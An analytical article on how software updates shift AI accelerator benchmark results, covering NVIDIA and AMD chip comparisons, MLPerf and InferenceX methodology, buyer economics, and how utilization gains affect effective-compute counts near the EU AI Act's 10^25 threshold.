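Over these months, the gains depended more on the model than on whether it ran on the GB300 or the older GB200. The two chips gained about equally on the two Qwen models, and both gained far less on dense models. On Llama 3.1 405B in FP8, the GB300 became 2.5% faster between releases 25.11 and 26.02.01, and the GB200 became 4% faster by release 26.06.

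One reason is that mixture-of-experts training had more waste to remove, including the host delays and token exchanges that NVIDIA tackled for MLPerf v6.0. Engineers had already spent years improving kernels for dense models.

The gains may be smaller in practice because NVIDIA's tests force the router to send the same number of tokens to every expert. In real training, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold those experts delay the rest.

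Dense models are still gaining some speed on the GB300. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* reports that its rack of 72 GB300s trained Llama 3.1 8B in 11.59 minutes, compared with 14.25 in v5.1. The 18.7% improvement Lambda cites is the reduction in time, equivalent to a 1.23x speedup. Lambda attributes the gain purely to software. The difference is well outside MLPerf's noise, but Lambda doesn't say whether the batch size or learning rate changed, so "same-chip speedup" is the safer term.

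Llama 3.1 8B was new to MLPerf in v5.1, so the baseline was a first attempt. The older Llama 2 70B fine-tuning test shows no such gain. NVIDIA finished it in 0.40 minutes in v5.1 on 512 GPUs of the GB300's generation, and its v6.0 table gives 0.4 minutes on 512 GB300s. Rounding could hide a change of about a tenth, but not a speedup of 1.23 times.

Gains shrink with age, but the age of the model and its code seems to matter at least as much as the age of the chip. Comparing the GB200 and GB300 can't settle how much each factor contributes, because the two chips are too close in age and design. A better test would be to run a new mixture-of-experts model on H100s with successive software releases for a year, but many of NVIDIA's latest kernels depend on Blackwell hardware, and release 26.08's table has no H100 results.

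### Who gets the gains

Companies that use the vendor's own software get nearly all the improvement. In v6.0, NVIDIA's single-rack time for Llama 3.1 8B was 11.75 minutes, and HPE, GigaComputing and Nebius took between 11.82 and 11.87, all within 2.5% of Lambda's time. AMD's partners stayed within 6% of AMD's own Llama results. There were ten of them in that round, a record according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026).

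These companies all prepared for a benchmark, often with the vendor's help, and ordinary customers can do worse on the same chip. Patel and Nishball found that on one of Google Cloud's older H100 services, MFU was about 10% below average for models the size of Llama 70B and 15–20% below for a mixture-of-experts model. They argue its customers should pay correspondingly less. NVIDIA has since begun to recognize clouds that match its reference speeds, which gives customers something to check in a contract.

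The choice of framework can matter much more. NVIDIA's 1.5-times gain on the GB300 was for Megatron Core, its own library. NVIDIA also reports gains on DeepSeek-V3 of about six times for TorchTitan, PyTorch's training framework, and nearly ten times for JAX, a framework from Google. These are the largest training gains in its announcement, but they are mostly due to how slow the starting code was.

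Digital Citizen gives the figures behind these gains. JAX went from 418 tokens per second per GPU in January 2026 to 4,082. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's own library, had already reached 4,357 in November 2025, before either gain, so JAX was still slower even after a tenfold speedup. TorchTitan rose from 199 TFLOP/s, which Digital Citizen calls an unoptimized baseline, to 1,197, matching Megatron Core's speed in February.

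Patel and Nishball had complained about this delay a year earlier. They accepted that new features would appear in NVIDIA's framework first, but wanted them in ordinary PyTorch within a month. They also wanted NVIDIA to move engineers from NeMo to PyTorch, which many researchers prefer.

### What "up to" leaves out

Vendors usually advertise the largest gain in a round. NVIDIA's headline for v3.0 was the 17% gain on BERT, but the four benchmarks with published per-chip gains improved by about 10% on average. In v3.1, the 57% gain on the recommender DLRMv2 was the largest across three cluster sizes, while GPT-3 gained about 11%.

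The largest of several gains can look impressive even when nothing unusual has happened. Suppose the gains on eight benchmarks are normally distributed, with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of the eight will be about 15% on average, nearly twice the mean. Multiplying the headline figures from several rounds makes the overstatement worse, because each figure may come from a different benchmark.

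Release tables are a better guide because they also include results that barely moved or got worse. Llama 3 70B on the H100, for example, became 4% slower between releases 25.07 and 25.11. But the list of models changes too. The Llama models, which had been gaining little, are missing from release 26.08's table, while the mixture-of-experts models remain. Those had been gaining a lot, so an average over the remaining rows would overstate how much the software had improved for everyone.

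A change in settings can also look like an improvement in the code. On 64 B200s, GPT-OSS-120B went from 8,047 tokens per second per GPU in release 26.02 to 13,722 in 26.02.01. In the older test, NVIDIA spread the experts over all 64 GPUs, so tokens had to cross the slower network between servers. In the newer one, it kept each set of experts within the eight GPUs of one server. Changing the layout without updating the software would probably have produced much of that 1.7-times gain.

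Qwen3 30B on the H100 appears to have slowed by half between releases 25.09 and 25.11, from 10,494 to 5,275 tokens per second. But the earlier test let overloaded experts discard tokens, and the later one processed every token, so the two runs did different work.

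## What moving software does to comparisons between chips

A benchmark score measures a chip and its software on a particular date, so the ratio between two chips' scores can change by half in a few weeks even though the chips stay the same. Comparing a new chip with its predecessor's first results is especially misleading, because software updates have usually made the older chip much faster since then.

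### Splitting a generational speedup

A new chip's lead over its predecessor's first result is the product of two ratios:

new chip now / old chip at launch = (old chip now / old chip at launch) × (new chip now / old chip now)

The old chip's current speed cancels out, so the equation is exact if every figure is for the same workload. The old chip's gain is a software speedup that its owners already have. The ratio of the two chips' current speeds is the speedup a buyer gets today by choosing the new chip.

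For MLPerf Training v2.1 in November 2022, NVIDIA reported that the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its first submission. But software had by then made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast, so the H100 was at most 2.6 times as fast as the A100 in its latest results. Anyone who used the 6.7 figure to choose between the chips would have overestimated the H100's advantage by a factor of about 2.5.

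Multiplying "up to" figures from different benchmarks can overstate the total gain. Suppose software made the old chip 2.5 times as fast on one test and 1.5 times as fast on another, and the new chip is 1.5 times as fast as the updated old chip on the first test and 2.6 times as fast on the second. The total gains are 3.75 and 3.9 times, but multiplying the two maximums gives 6.5.

NVIDIA reports a total of 6.7, although no benchmark's total can exceed the product of the two maxima, which is 6.5. Rounding can explain the difference (2.54 × 2.64 is 6.71), but only if a single benchmark, which NVIDIA doesn't name, came very close to both maxima.

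The A100 baselines also differ in age. Five of the eight come from v0.7, in 2020, while the baseline for the object detector RetinaNet comes from v2.0, only one round before the comparison. NVIDIA adjusted the first A100 result where v2.0 had raised the accuracy requirement, so some of the ratios can't be calculated directly from published scores.

Even the ratio of current speeds partly reflects software. The H100's BERT entry used FP8, which the A100 doesn't support, and NVIDIA found that its Transformer Engine library made BERT training 37% faster on the same H100s. If the 2.6 is for BERT, the H100 would have been only about 1.9 times as fast as the A100 without that library. The H100 was also running its first round of training software, and its BERT speed rose another 17% by the next round.

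A more recent comparison shows how updating only one chip's result can inflate its lead. Digital Citizen reports that the GB300 trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, 2.7 times the GB200's 606. Six months earlier, the GB300 reached 1,088, which would have been 1.8 times the GB200's result. The two chips have the same peak 8-bit throughput, so most of the reported gap probably comes from software and settings.

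### The argument over the MI300X's launch figures

At the MI300X's launch on December 6, 2023, AMD claimed a lead over the H100 of up to 20% for single chips and up to 60% for eight-chip servers, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA fires back at AMD saying its new MI300X chip is faster*. AMD got the 60% figure with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, using whichever batch size gave each server its highest throughput. Memory probably explains much of the 60% lead. BLOOM's 16-bit weights take up 352 GB, which leaves about 1,180 GB for requests on eight MI300Xs but only 288 GB on eight H100s.

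NVIDIA disputed another launch figure, AMD's claim that the MI300X ran Llama 2 70B 1.4 times as fast as the H100. AMD had run the H100 with vLLM. NVIDIA used its own serving library, TensorRT-LLM, with FP8 arithmetic and replied that the H100 was twice as fast "if benchmarked properly." NVIDIA kept AMD's eight-chip setup, 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, but it didn't run an MI300X. It estimated that chip's speed by running vLLM on the H100 and applying AMD's claimed lead.

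AMD (2023) answered on December 15 with newer MI300X software and several H100 configurations. All these figures are for one request at a time:

| AMD's test | MI300X | H100 | MI300X speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | vLLM, 16-bit | vLLM, 16-bit | 1.4 |
| December 15 | Newer vLLM setup, 16-bit | vLLM, 16-bit | 2.1 |
| December 15 | Newer vLLM setup, 16-bit | TensorRT-LLM, 16-bit | 1.3 |
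| December 15 | Newer vLLM setup, 16-bit | TensorRT-LLM, FP8 | About 1 (AMD gives no figure) |

If the H100's vLLM speed stayed the same, AMD's new software made the MI300X 1.5 times as fast in about a month. Changing only the library made the H100 1.6 times as fast. Both gains are larger than the lead AMD announced at launch.

NVIDIA did not make clear what the H100 was twice as fast as. TweakTown took this to mean the MI300X, but AMD's figures fit better if NVIDIA meant the H100 in AMD's own test. By mid-December the MI300X was 2.1 times as fast as that H100 baseline and about level with the H100 running TensorRT-LLM in FP8, so the better-tuned H100 must also have been roughly twice as fast as the baseline.

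AMD ran the same serving program, vLLM, with the same number format on both chips. That is a fair test of the hardware only if vLLM uses both chips equally well, and here it probably didn't. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of a single request, and the MI300X has 1.6 times as much as the H100, so its 2.1-times lead suggests that vLLM used the H100 less efficiently.

NVIDIA's test was a better guide to what an H100 owner could get, but it ran the H100 in an 8-bit format (FP8) while the MI300X figure was for a 16-bit format. AMD objected to this and noted that vLLM didn't yet support FP8.

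Even NVIDIA's tuned system was far from its hardware limit. In FP8, each of the eight H100s had to read about 8.75 GB of weights per token. Reading them 128 times takes a third of a second, but the whole request took 1.7 seconds. Because most of that time went to things other than reading weights, the result depended heavily on software.

NVIDIA also argued that services don't normally handle one request at a time. With a 2.5-second response limit, its server completed more than five requests per second, compared with about 0.6 when it handled them one at a time. AMD's reply included no equivalent test, so the exchange didn't settle which chip was better for a busy service. Eight months later, the MI300X was slightly behind the H100 on this model in its first MLPerf results.

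### New chips on young software

Comparing the two chips on the same date avoids an outdated baseline but can bias the result the other way, because engineers have had longer to tune software for the older chip. In its first MLPerf Training round, v6.1, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin trained DeepSeek-V3 1.94 times as fast as the same number of GB300s (4.14 minutes against 8.03). NVIDIA reports that it was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests, and the geometric mean of all seven is about 1.56.

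NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin with GB300 results from the same round, after GB300 had had a year of tuning. An older baseline would have made the new chip look better. On Llama 3.1 8B, Lambda made its 72-GPU GB300 system 1.23 times as fast between v5.1 and v6.0. Multiplying that by Vera Rubin's 1.6-times lead in v6.1 gives about 2.0, so NVIDIA could have advertised a doubling over the v5.1 result on this test as well.

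Vera Rubin's lead over the GB300 may still grow. NVIDIA's unverified reruns with newer software were faster on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS-20B and the recommender DLRMv4. The GB300 might also gain from the new software, so the reruns alone don't show how the lead changed. NVIDIA describes Vera Rubin's software as already highly mature. If so, it has less inefficiency left to remove than the GB300's software had in its first year.

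Software for the older chip can also lag if the workload is new. Koparkar reports a provisional result from MLPerf Endpoints in which Vera Rubin served the language model Kimi K3 with more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt.

| System | GPUs | Simultaneous requests | Tokens/s | Tokens/s per user | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | 32 | 1,024 | 41,414 | 50.4 | 100.9 kW |
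| GB300 | 48 | 48 | 2,210 | 56.2 | 60 kW |

That is 28 times the throughput per GPU. In Inference v6.1, however, the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu (2026) puts Vera Rubin's lead at 95%. The chips are the same, so much of the larger lead probably comes from the software and settings for the new Kimi K3 test. The GB300 system was handling one request per GPU, while Vera Rubin was handling 32. Vera Rubin's users also waited longer for answers to start, with a 90th-percentile time to first token of 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds on the GB300 system.

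For a buyer, a new chip's speed advantage has to justify its price. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball estimated that a typical large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server, or roughly $31,000 per GPU, and $3.9 million for a 72-GPU GB200 rack, or roughly $54,000 per GPU. Both prices include networking and storage. After adding running costs, they calculated that a GB200 cost about 1.6 times as much per GPU to own as an H100, so it had to be more than 1.6 times as fast to do more work per dollar.

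In MLPerf results from June 2025, 512 GB200s trained Llama 3.1 405B 2.2 times as fast as 512 H100s, or about 1.4 times as fast per dollar. But Patel and Nishball reported that no one had yet completed a large-scale training run on the GB200, because its software was immature and the connections within its racks kept failing. At 2.2 times the speed, a GB200 could lose about 27% of its time to such faults before an H100 that never failed offered better performance per dollar.

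By November, the switch to 4-bit training and other software improvements had raised the GB200's lead to 3.2 times, which would give it twice the older chip's work per dollar if the cost ratio was still 1.6. A buyer relying only on the June result would have considerably underestimated the GB200. In the same round, NVIDIA put the newer GB300 at more than four times the previous generation's speed on this model, but the GB300 has a different price, so the GB200's break-even point doesn't apply to it.

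### Same software or best software

Even when testers compare both chips on the same date, they still have to choose the software. Running the same open-source program on both seems the most neutral option, and it suits a company that wants to move its service between vendors without rewriting it. But one program can have excellent kernels for one chip and poor ones for another, a problem that affected AMD's launch tests.

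*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared AMD's MI355X with NVIDIA's B200 on DeepSeek-R1. Both ran SGLang, an open-source serving program, in FP8, with separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating answers. The MI355X was slightly ahead at some middle response speeds and slightly behind at the extremes. The B200 pulled ahead when it ran TensorRT-LLM instead. It was also clearly ahead in FP4, where AMD's optimizations worked well separately but poorly in combination.

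Two chips can also run different code under the same program name. For GPT-OSS-120B, the MI355X was still running AMD's modified copy of vLLM 0.10.1, because the current official version crashed on it. NVIDIA's chips had become faster as they moved to version 0.13.0.

Giving each chip its best available software is closer to what a large buyer with good engineers will do, but the result then depends partly on how hard each side tried to find the best setup. The vendor's own library isn't always the best choice. When DeepSeek V4 Pro came out in April 2026, TensorRT-LLM had a kernel written for layers 4,096 numbers wide, but the model's layers were 7,168 wide. According to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026), NVIDIA engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch. For more than a week, the default settings produced invalid text without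 crashing immediately. A speed test that didn't check the output could have counted this as a success.

The best approach is to publish both comparisons. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) did this on eight-GPU servers, using vLLM as well as TensorRT-LLM and ATOM, AMD's own serving engine. It found that the MI355X produced up to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar, even though the B200 was faster in some tests. TensorWave, a cloud company that specializes in AMD chips, supplied the MI355Xs, so the result needs independent confirmation. The result also depends on prices, which can change as quickly as software.

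### Testing continuously

Another remedy is to keep repeating the test. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a benchmark, now called InferenceX, that ran open-source serving software on hundreds of chips every night. Each test varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots total throughput against the speed each user gets, because which chip is better can depend on that speed. On DeepSeek-R1, for instance, each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens per second per user, but had almost no advantage at 130.

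The chips improved unevenly in repeated tests. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the MI355X nearly doubled its throughput on DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 at the same response speed. The B200 made only minor gains with SGLang over a similar period, and the H200's speed with TensorRT-LLM hadn't changed in four months. By February, a comparison from early December would have been badly out of date for the MI355X but still accurate for the H200.

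The changes are larger still when a model is new. On the day DeepSeek V4 Pro was released, the MI355X could run only an 8-bit version, at one or two tokens per second per user, slower than people read. About a month later, its throughput had risen more than a hundredfold and it beat the H200 at some response speeds, so even an accurate release-day ranking would have been nearly useless by then. Shan and colleagues attribute almost all of the throughput gain to replacing slow fallback code with proper kernels, though part came from switching to a 4-bit version. Over roughly six weeks, the B200's throughput with vLLM rose about 1.7 times at the same power.

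Disputes about the rules still arise in continuous testing. Chen and colleagues asked AMD and NVIDIA to supply configurations close to those in their public documentation. NVIDIA's DeepSeek setup included a warm-up phase that compiled some kernels before timing began. AMD hadn't realized this was allowed. The parties agreed to ban warm-up and make the test up to five times as long, so that compilation would take a smaller share of the total time.

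AMD long used private software packages for its InferenceX tests, and Patel and colleagues warn that results from before about January 2026 aren't directly comparable with later ones. The MI325X apparently lost some optimizations when it moved to the official version of vLLM, so its earlier speed was available only to people who used AMD's package.

InferenceX no longer tests every combination each night, because there are too many. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* says the benchmark now reruns a test when something in the configuration changes, such as a software release or driver. An old chip's latest result can therefore be much older than a new chip's, so both dates matter when comparing them. The public logs also show the exact software and settings.

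The original tests used random text, which prevented the chips from reusing stored attention state between requests. A newer test, AgentX, replays the structure of real coding-agent sessions, where most of each request comes from that stored state. SemiAnalysis considers the fixed-length tests a cleaner measure of chips and kernels, while AgentX results also depend on routing, cache capacity and transfers between servers. A chip could therefore rank higher on one test than on the other even if both results are correct.

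### Whether a buyer should count on future gains

Vendors encourage buyers to expect further improvement. According to DataCenterNews, NVIDIA's position is that software can keep lowering the cost of inference after the hardware is installed. There is a good case for considering this when choosing a chip. Companies use chips for years, so the total work a chip does matters more than its speed on delivery. Ignoring future gains also favors the older chip, which has already had most of its improvements.

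The case against counting future software gains is that the buyer pays now for improvements no one has promised. Gains differ greatly between models, and the H100's gains eventually almost stopped. Competing chips improve too, so only the difference between their gains should affect the choice. A buyer who expects large improvements could buy the older chip or rent, then switch once the new chip's software is better. The companies selling the chips are the strongest advocates of counting future gains.

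A buyer can calculate how much faster software must make a new chip to justify buying it, instead of forecasting the speedup. Suppose the new chip costs 1.6 times as much to own as an old one but is only 1.3 times as fast today. If the old chip doesn't improve, the new one has to average 1.23 times its present speed over its life to break even. Over a four-year life, software has to make the chip 1.26 times as fast if the gain builds up evenly during the first year and then stops, or 1.46 times as fast if the whole gain arrives after two years.

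The H100's 1.27x gain on GPT-3 in its first year of MLPerf results would barely have been enough. The GB300's 1.45x gain on DeepSeek-V3 in about seven months would have been more than enough, but a buyer training dense models got much less, so the same chip could be worth its price to one customer and not to another. It therefore seems reasonable to count a modest early gain if the buyer's own models are new and the vendor is still working on them. A purchase that depends on a large gain in the third year is risky.

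### Chips missing from a round

None of these methods can rank a chip that nobody tested. NVIDIA was the only vendor whose chips had results on all seven tests in Training v6.1. Google (2026) published ten results in that round, but they were split between its Ironwood TPUs and NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. A chip may have no entry on a test because it is slow at that work, because its software is unfinished, or because the vendor decided the engineering effort wasn't worthwhile.

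The best result in a round doesn't show which chip is fastest, because entries use different numbers of chips. The best DeepSeek-V3 time in v6.1 came from 10,240 GB300s, although Vera Rubin was nearly twice as fast per chip. In Inference v6.1, 512 of AMD's MI355Xs had the highest throughput on DeepSeek-R1, but NVIDIA's GB300 and GB200 entries used 288 GPUs.

If the H100 is missing from the latest round, an analyst could estimate Vera Rubin's lead over it by multiplying the GB300's old lead over the H100 by Vera Rubin's new lead over the GB300. This works only if both leads are for the same task and the H100 has since improved by the same factor as the GB300. NVIDIA's headline figures of four times and two times would give a lead of eight times, but the first is for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, and the second is for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model.

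## What software speedups do to counts of effective compute

A company choosing between two chips needs a ratio. Forecasters and regulators usually need a total, such as how much computing went into one model or how much the whole industry has. A common measure is effective compute, which is the arithmetic performed multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, or how little arithmetic a training method needs compared with the methods of a base year. It is the product of five factors:

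effective compute = chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilization × algorithmic efficiency

The first four factors give the maximum number of operations. One H100 running at its full BF16 rate for an hour would do 3.56 × 10^18 operations (*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, 2026). Utilization is the share of that maximum that the chip actually does.

Most library speedups, including FlashAttention, raise utilization, because faster kernels, fusion and shorter waits bring the chip closer to its specified peak throughput. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures progress by the number of operations that training needs, so it leaves out FlashAttention, which saves time and energy without changing that number. A training method that reaches the same quality with fewer examples raises algorithmic efficiency rather than utilization.

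A new number format raises the peak speed used to count effective compute, but utilization usually falls at the same time. In Patel and Nishball's GPT-3 test of December 2024, FP8 doubled the H100's peak but raised useful work per second only 1.46-fold. An analyst who doubled the peak without lowering utilization would overstate the FP8 speed by 37%.

### A training run near the EU threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the threshold as a way to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Developers of such models have extra duties. Whether a training run exceeds the threshold can depend on how old the developer's software is.

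Suppose a developer trains a model on 3,000 H100s for 90 days. That is 23.3 billion chip-seconds, enough for 2.31 × 10^25 operations at the full BF16 rate. The table applies the utilization that Patel and Nishball measured at the beginning and end of 2024. They measured it on only 128 chips, so a cluster of 3,000 might have somewhat lower utilization.

| Software and format | MFU | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10^25 |
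|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024, BF16 | 34% | 7.8 × 10^24 | 115 |
| December 2024, BF16 | 54% | 1.25 × 10^25 | 72 |
| January 2024, FP8 | 29.5% | 1.36 × 10^25 | 66 |
| December 2024, FP8 | 39.5% | 1.82 × 10^25 | 49 |

In BF16, the run crosses the threshold at 43% utilization. The developer could therefore go from well below the threshold to well above it without buying more chips or training longer.

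A faster library alone doesn't put a planned model over the compute threshold. If the developer keeps the same model and the same number of tokens, the newer software does the same 7.8 × 10^24 operations in 57 days instead of 90. The total rises only if the developer uses the spare time to train a larger model or to train on more data. In that case the threshold works as intended, because the model got more training. Gains in algorithmic efficiency are different because they can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, without changing the legal count.

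MFU excludes recomputation, which makes the count less clear. If the software repeated the whole forward pass to save memory, the run at 34% would have performed about 1.05 × 10^25 operations on the hardware, although the model required only 7.8 × 10^24. A developer this close to the threshold needs to know whether the rule counts repeated operations. The European Commission can also amend the threshold, so the figure in force at the time applies.

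Epoch AI argues that regulators who use a compute threshold will have to raise it over time or cope with a large number of qualifying models. In a joint post with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI adds that training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute. Developers now also use a lot of compute to produce synthetic data and train models to reason. Much of that work is generating text, so serving software can speed up parts of training too.

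US export controls on chips use a measure that software doesn't affect. The October 2023 version rates a chip by its "total processing performance", which is its peak throughput on dense matrices in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the format. Its main threshold was 4,800. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 (989 × 16) and FP8 (1,979 × 8).

A measure based on peak throughput is easy to check from a datasheet, and the chip's owner can't change it by rewriting code. But under a limit on peak throughput, better software can increase the work the chips do. With the December software, 3,000 H100s do as much BF16 training as about 4,800 did with January's. A developer who can't import more chips can still get that increase by updating its libraries.

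### Missing the gain, or counting it twice

An analyst who counts chips by specification misses the software gain. In Patel and Nishball's test, an H100 did about 1.6 times as much BF16 work in December 2024 as in January, but the analyst would count it the same in both months. Assuming a fixed utilization of 40% doesn't solve this, because it would overstate January's work by 18% and understate December's by 26%.

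Benchmark results include software speedups, which makes them attractive for counting effective compute. A comment under Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' summary of ways to estimate training compute calls peak performance "sometimes misleading" and MLPerf useful. But an analyst who treats a trend from MLPerf as hardware progress, then multiplies it by a separate factor for software, risks counting the software speedups twice.

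The H100's 6.7-fold lead over the A100's first MLPerf results already includes the A100's 2.5-fold software gain. Someone who took 6.7 as the hardware factor and multiplied it by 2.5 for software would count that gain twice and get almost 17. Measured speeds also already reflect utilization, so only peak specifications need a separate factor for it.

The same mistake can enter through algorithmic efficiency, which researchers can't observe directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual method. If capabilities C would follow training compute T in the absence of better algorithms, then

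C = A × T

and algorithmic progress A is whatever growth in capabilities T doesn't explain. Economists estimate productivity in a similar way, as the part of economic growth that extra labor and capital can't account for.

Whether A includes gains in utilization therefore depends on how the analyst measures T. Better utilization raises T if T is the number of operations performed, but if T is chip-hours or spending, it raises A instead and looks like an improvement in algorithms. Suppose utilization rises 1.6-fold in a year while algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. An analyst who measures T in chip-hours will find that A grew 4.5-fold. Multiplying that estimate by a separate software factor of 1.6 would count the utilization gain twice and give about 7.

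### Where each estimate puts utilization

Epoch AI estimates training compute in two main ways, described in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The first counts the operations that the model's design and training data require, usually six per parameter per token for language models. The second multiplies training time, number of chips, peak throughput and utilization. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, Epoch AI prefers the first method when there is enough information, because the second usually requires a guess about utilization.

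Counting operations avoids the problem with software because a run of a given size takes the same number of operations whether the kernels are good or bad. The count stays correct even if nobody knows which library release the developer used, whereas the hardware method needs that information. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch estimates it from similar models of the same period, and the typical range for large runs is 30–50%.

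OpenAI reported that training its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 V100-days. At a 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 30%, that gives 8.1 × 10^21 operations. At 50% utilization, it would give 1.35 × 10^22.

A difference of that size matters little in a database whose most reliable category allows errors of up to a factor of three in either direction, but it matters much more near a legal threshold. Not knowing the number format can cause a larger error than not knowing the utilization. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, which was trained on one V100 for a week. Its developers didn't report the precision or whether they used the Tensor Cores, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

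Epoch also doesn't adjust its totals for number format, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. Switching to a faster format raises the count for a run of fixed duration, even though each operation is less precise.

Industry totals often use H100-equivalents, which express other chips as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 per TPU. The number of chips rose by about 65% in a quarter, but their computing power doubled because the newer ones were more powerful. These conversions normally use rated throughput, so if Google doubled the speed of those TPUs with a compiler update, the total would stay at 2 million.

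Utilization also falls outside the standard estimates of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a set performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year.

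Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that progress to particular inventions. They trained small models with one improvement removed at a time, then with several removed together. At that size, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, while the earlier estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain over the whole period. As with kernel speedups, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. All the tested changes together saved a factor of 7.9, compared with a product of 21.7.

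Their explanation is that the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. One was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers. Another was a rule for growing the model and its training data at the same rate. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable models in 2023, gave a total gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year, mostly from those two changes. The largest runs of that year used far more compute.

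The choice of baseline matters even more. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. The algorithmic factor in the identity is therefore much less certain than utilization, which engineers can measure on a running cluster.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from money instead of chips. They write the performance a developer can get for an investment i as

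performance = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Utilization logically belongs in f_h, because a better kernel gives the developer more operations per dollar. But the trend they use for f_h is the growth in FLOP/s per dollar, which doubled about every two years, and that describes what chips can do at their peak. The formula has room for library speedups, but the data behind it leaves them out.

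| Estimate | Basis | Where utilization goes |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first method | Model size and data | Not needed, because the count is of work done |
| Epoch AI, second method | Chips, time and peak | An explicit factor, often assumed |
| H100-equivalents | Chips shipped | Normally left out |
| Ho and colleagues; Gundlach and colleagues | Operations needed for a given performance | Left out |
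| Pilz and colleagues | Dollars | In f_h by definition, but missing from its trend |

### How much utilization adds to growth

One view is that software speedups are too limited to matter much in the long run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* classes kernels, parallelization, quantization and speculative decoding as "optimizations", which matter for cost but always have a limit. Utilization can't exceed 100%, while nobody knows of a similar limit on algorithmic efficiency.

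At 34% utilization, perfect software could make a chip at most 2.9 times as fast, about one year's gain on Ho and colleagues' trend. The H100's actual gain during 2024, from 34% to 54%, equaled about five months of that trend. That is substantial for one year, but the H100's speed barely improved after that.

Utilization in real training runs has risen even less clearly. Epoch AI considered it as a fourth cause of growth in training compute, after the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Only 22 models had estimates, and the upward trend was slight. Epoch AI left utilization out of an analysis of frontier models since 2018 because the data was poor and the effect small. That seems reasonable for a long-term trend. Even if utilization had risen from 30% to 50% over six years, it would have added about 9% a year, while training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

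But software work can matter even when the trend is flat. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* compares the effort to the Red Queen's race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where it takes constant running to stay in the same place. Each new chip does more arithmetic per second, so the same delay wastes more of its capacity, and each new kind of model needs new kernels. The GB200's BF16 peak is about 2.5 times the H100's. At 21% utilization, it would train no faster than an H100 at 54%.

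Software can therefore add almost nothing to the growth of utilization and still account for much of the growth in useful compute. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A forecaster extending a ten-year trend can mostly ignore utilization, provided engineers keep improving the software, but someone estimating how much useful compute a particular cluster will deliver next year has to include it, because a factor of 1.5 is larger than most other errors in that estimate.

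The case for treating software as extra chips is stronger for serving, because the gains are larger and arithmetic isn't usually the limit. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. For anyone running DeepSeek-R1 on the GB300, the 2.77-fold software gain was equivalent to ten months of that growth. The more cautious figure of 1.86, from NVIDIA's own entries, was equivalent to about six months.

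The effect is much smaller over a whole fleet. If a fifth of a company's output comes from machines that become 2.77 times as fast and its other machines stay the same, its total output rises by 35%. The H100s and older models in the fleet may gain almost nothing.

The extra capacity is unlikely to go unused. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When chips are scarce, a company that doubles its throughput can sell the extra tokens or use them for its own research, just as it could with more hardware.

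Epoch has begun to measure serving capacity separately because it can improve much more than FLOP/s would suggest (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares a new index for AI agents' work with ordinary 8-bit compute. The index grew 4.6-fold and 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, so the index's growth factor was 1.8 times as large.

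The index accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which have improved in newer hardware, so that extra factor doesn't measure software progress. Li's headline figures don't separate hardware from software, so multiplying the 4.6 by a serving gain from MLPerf could count some improvement twice.

### Whether the gains go to the leaders

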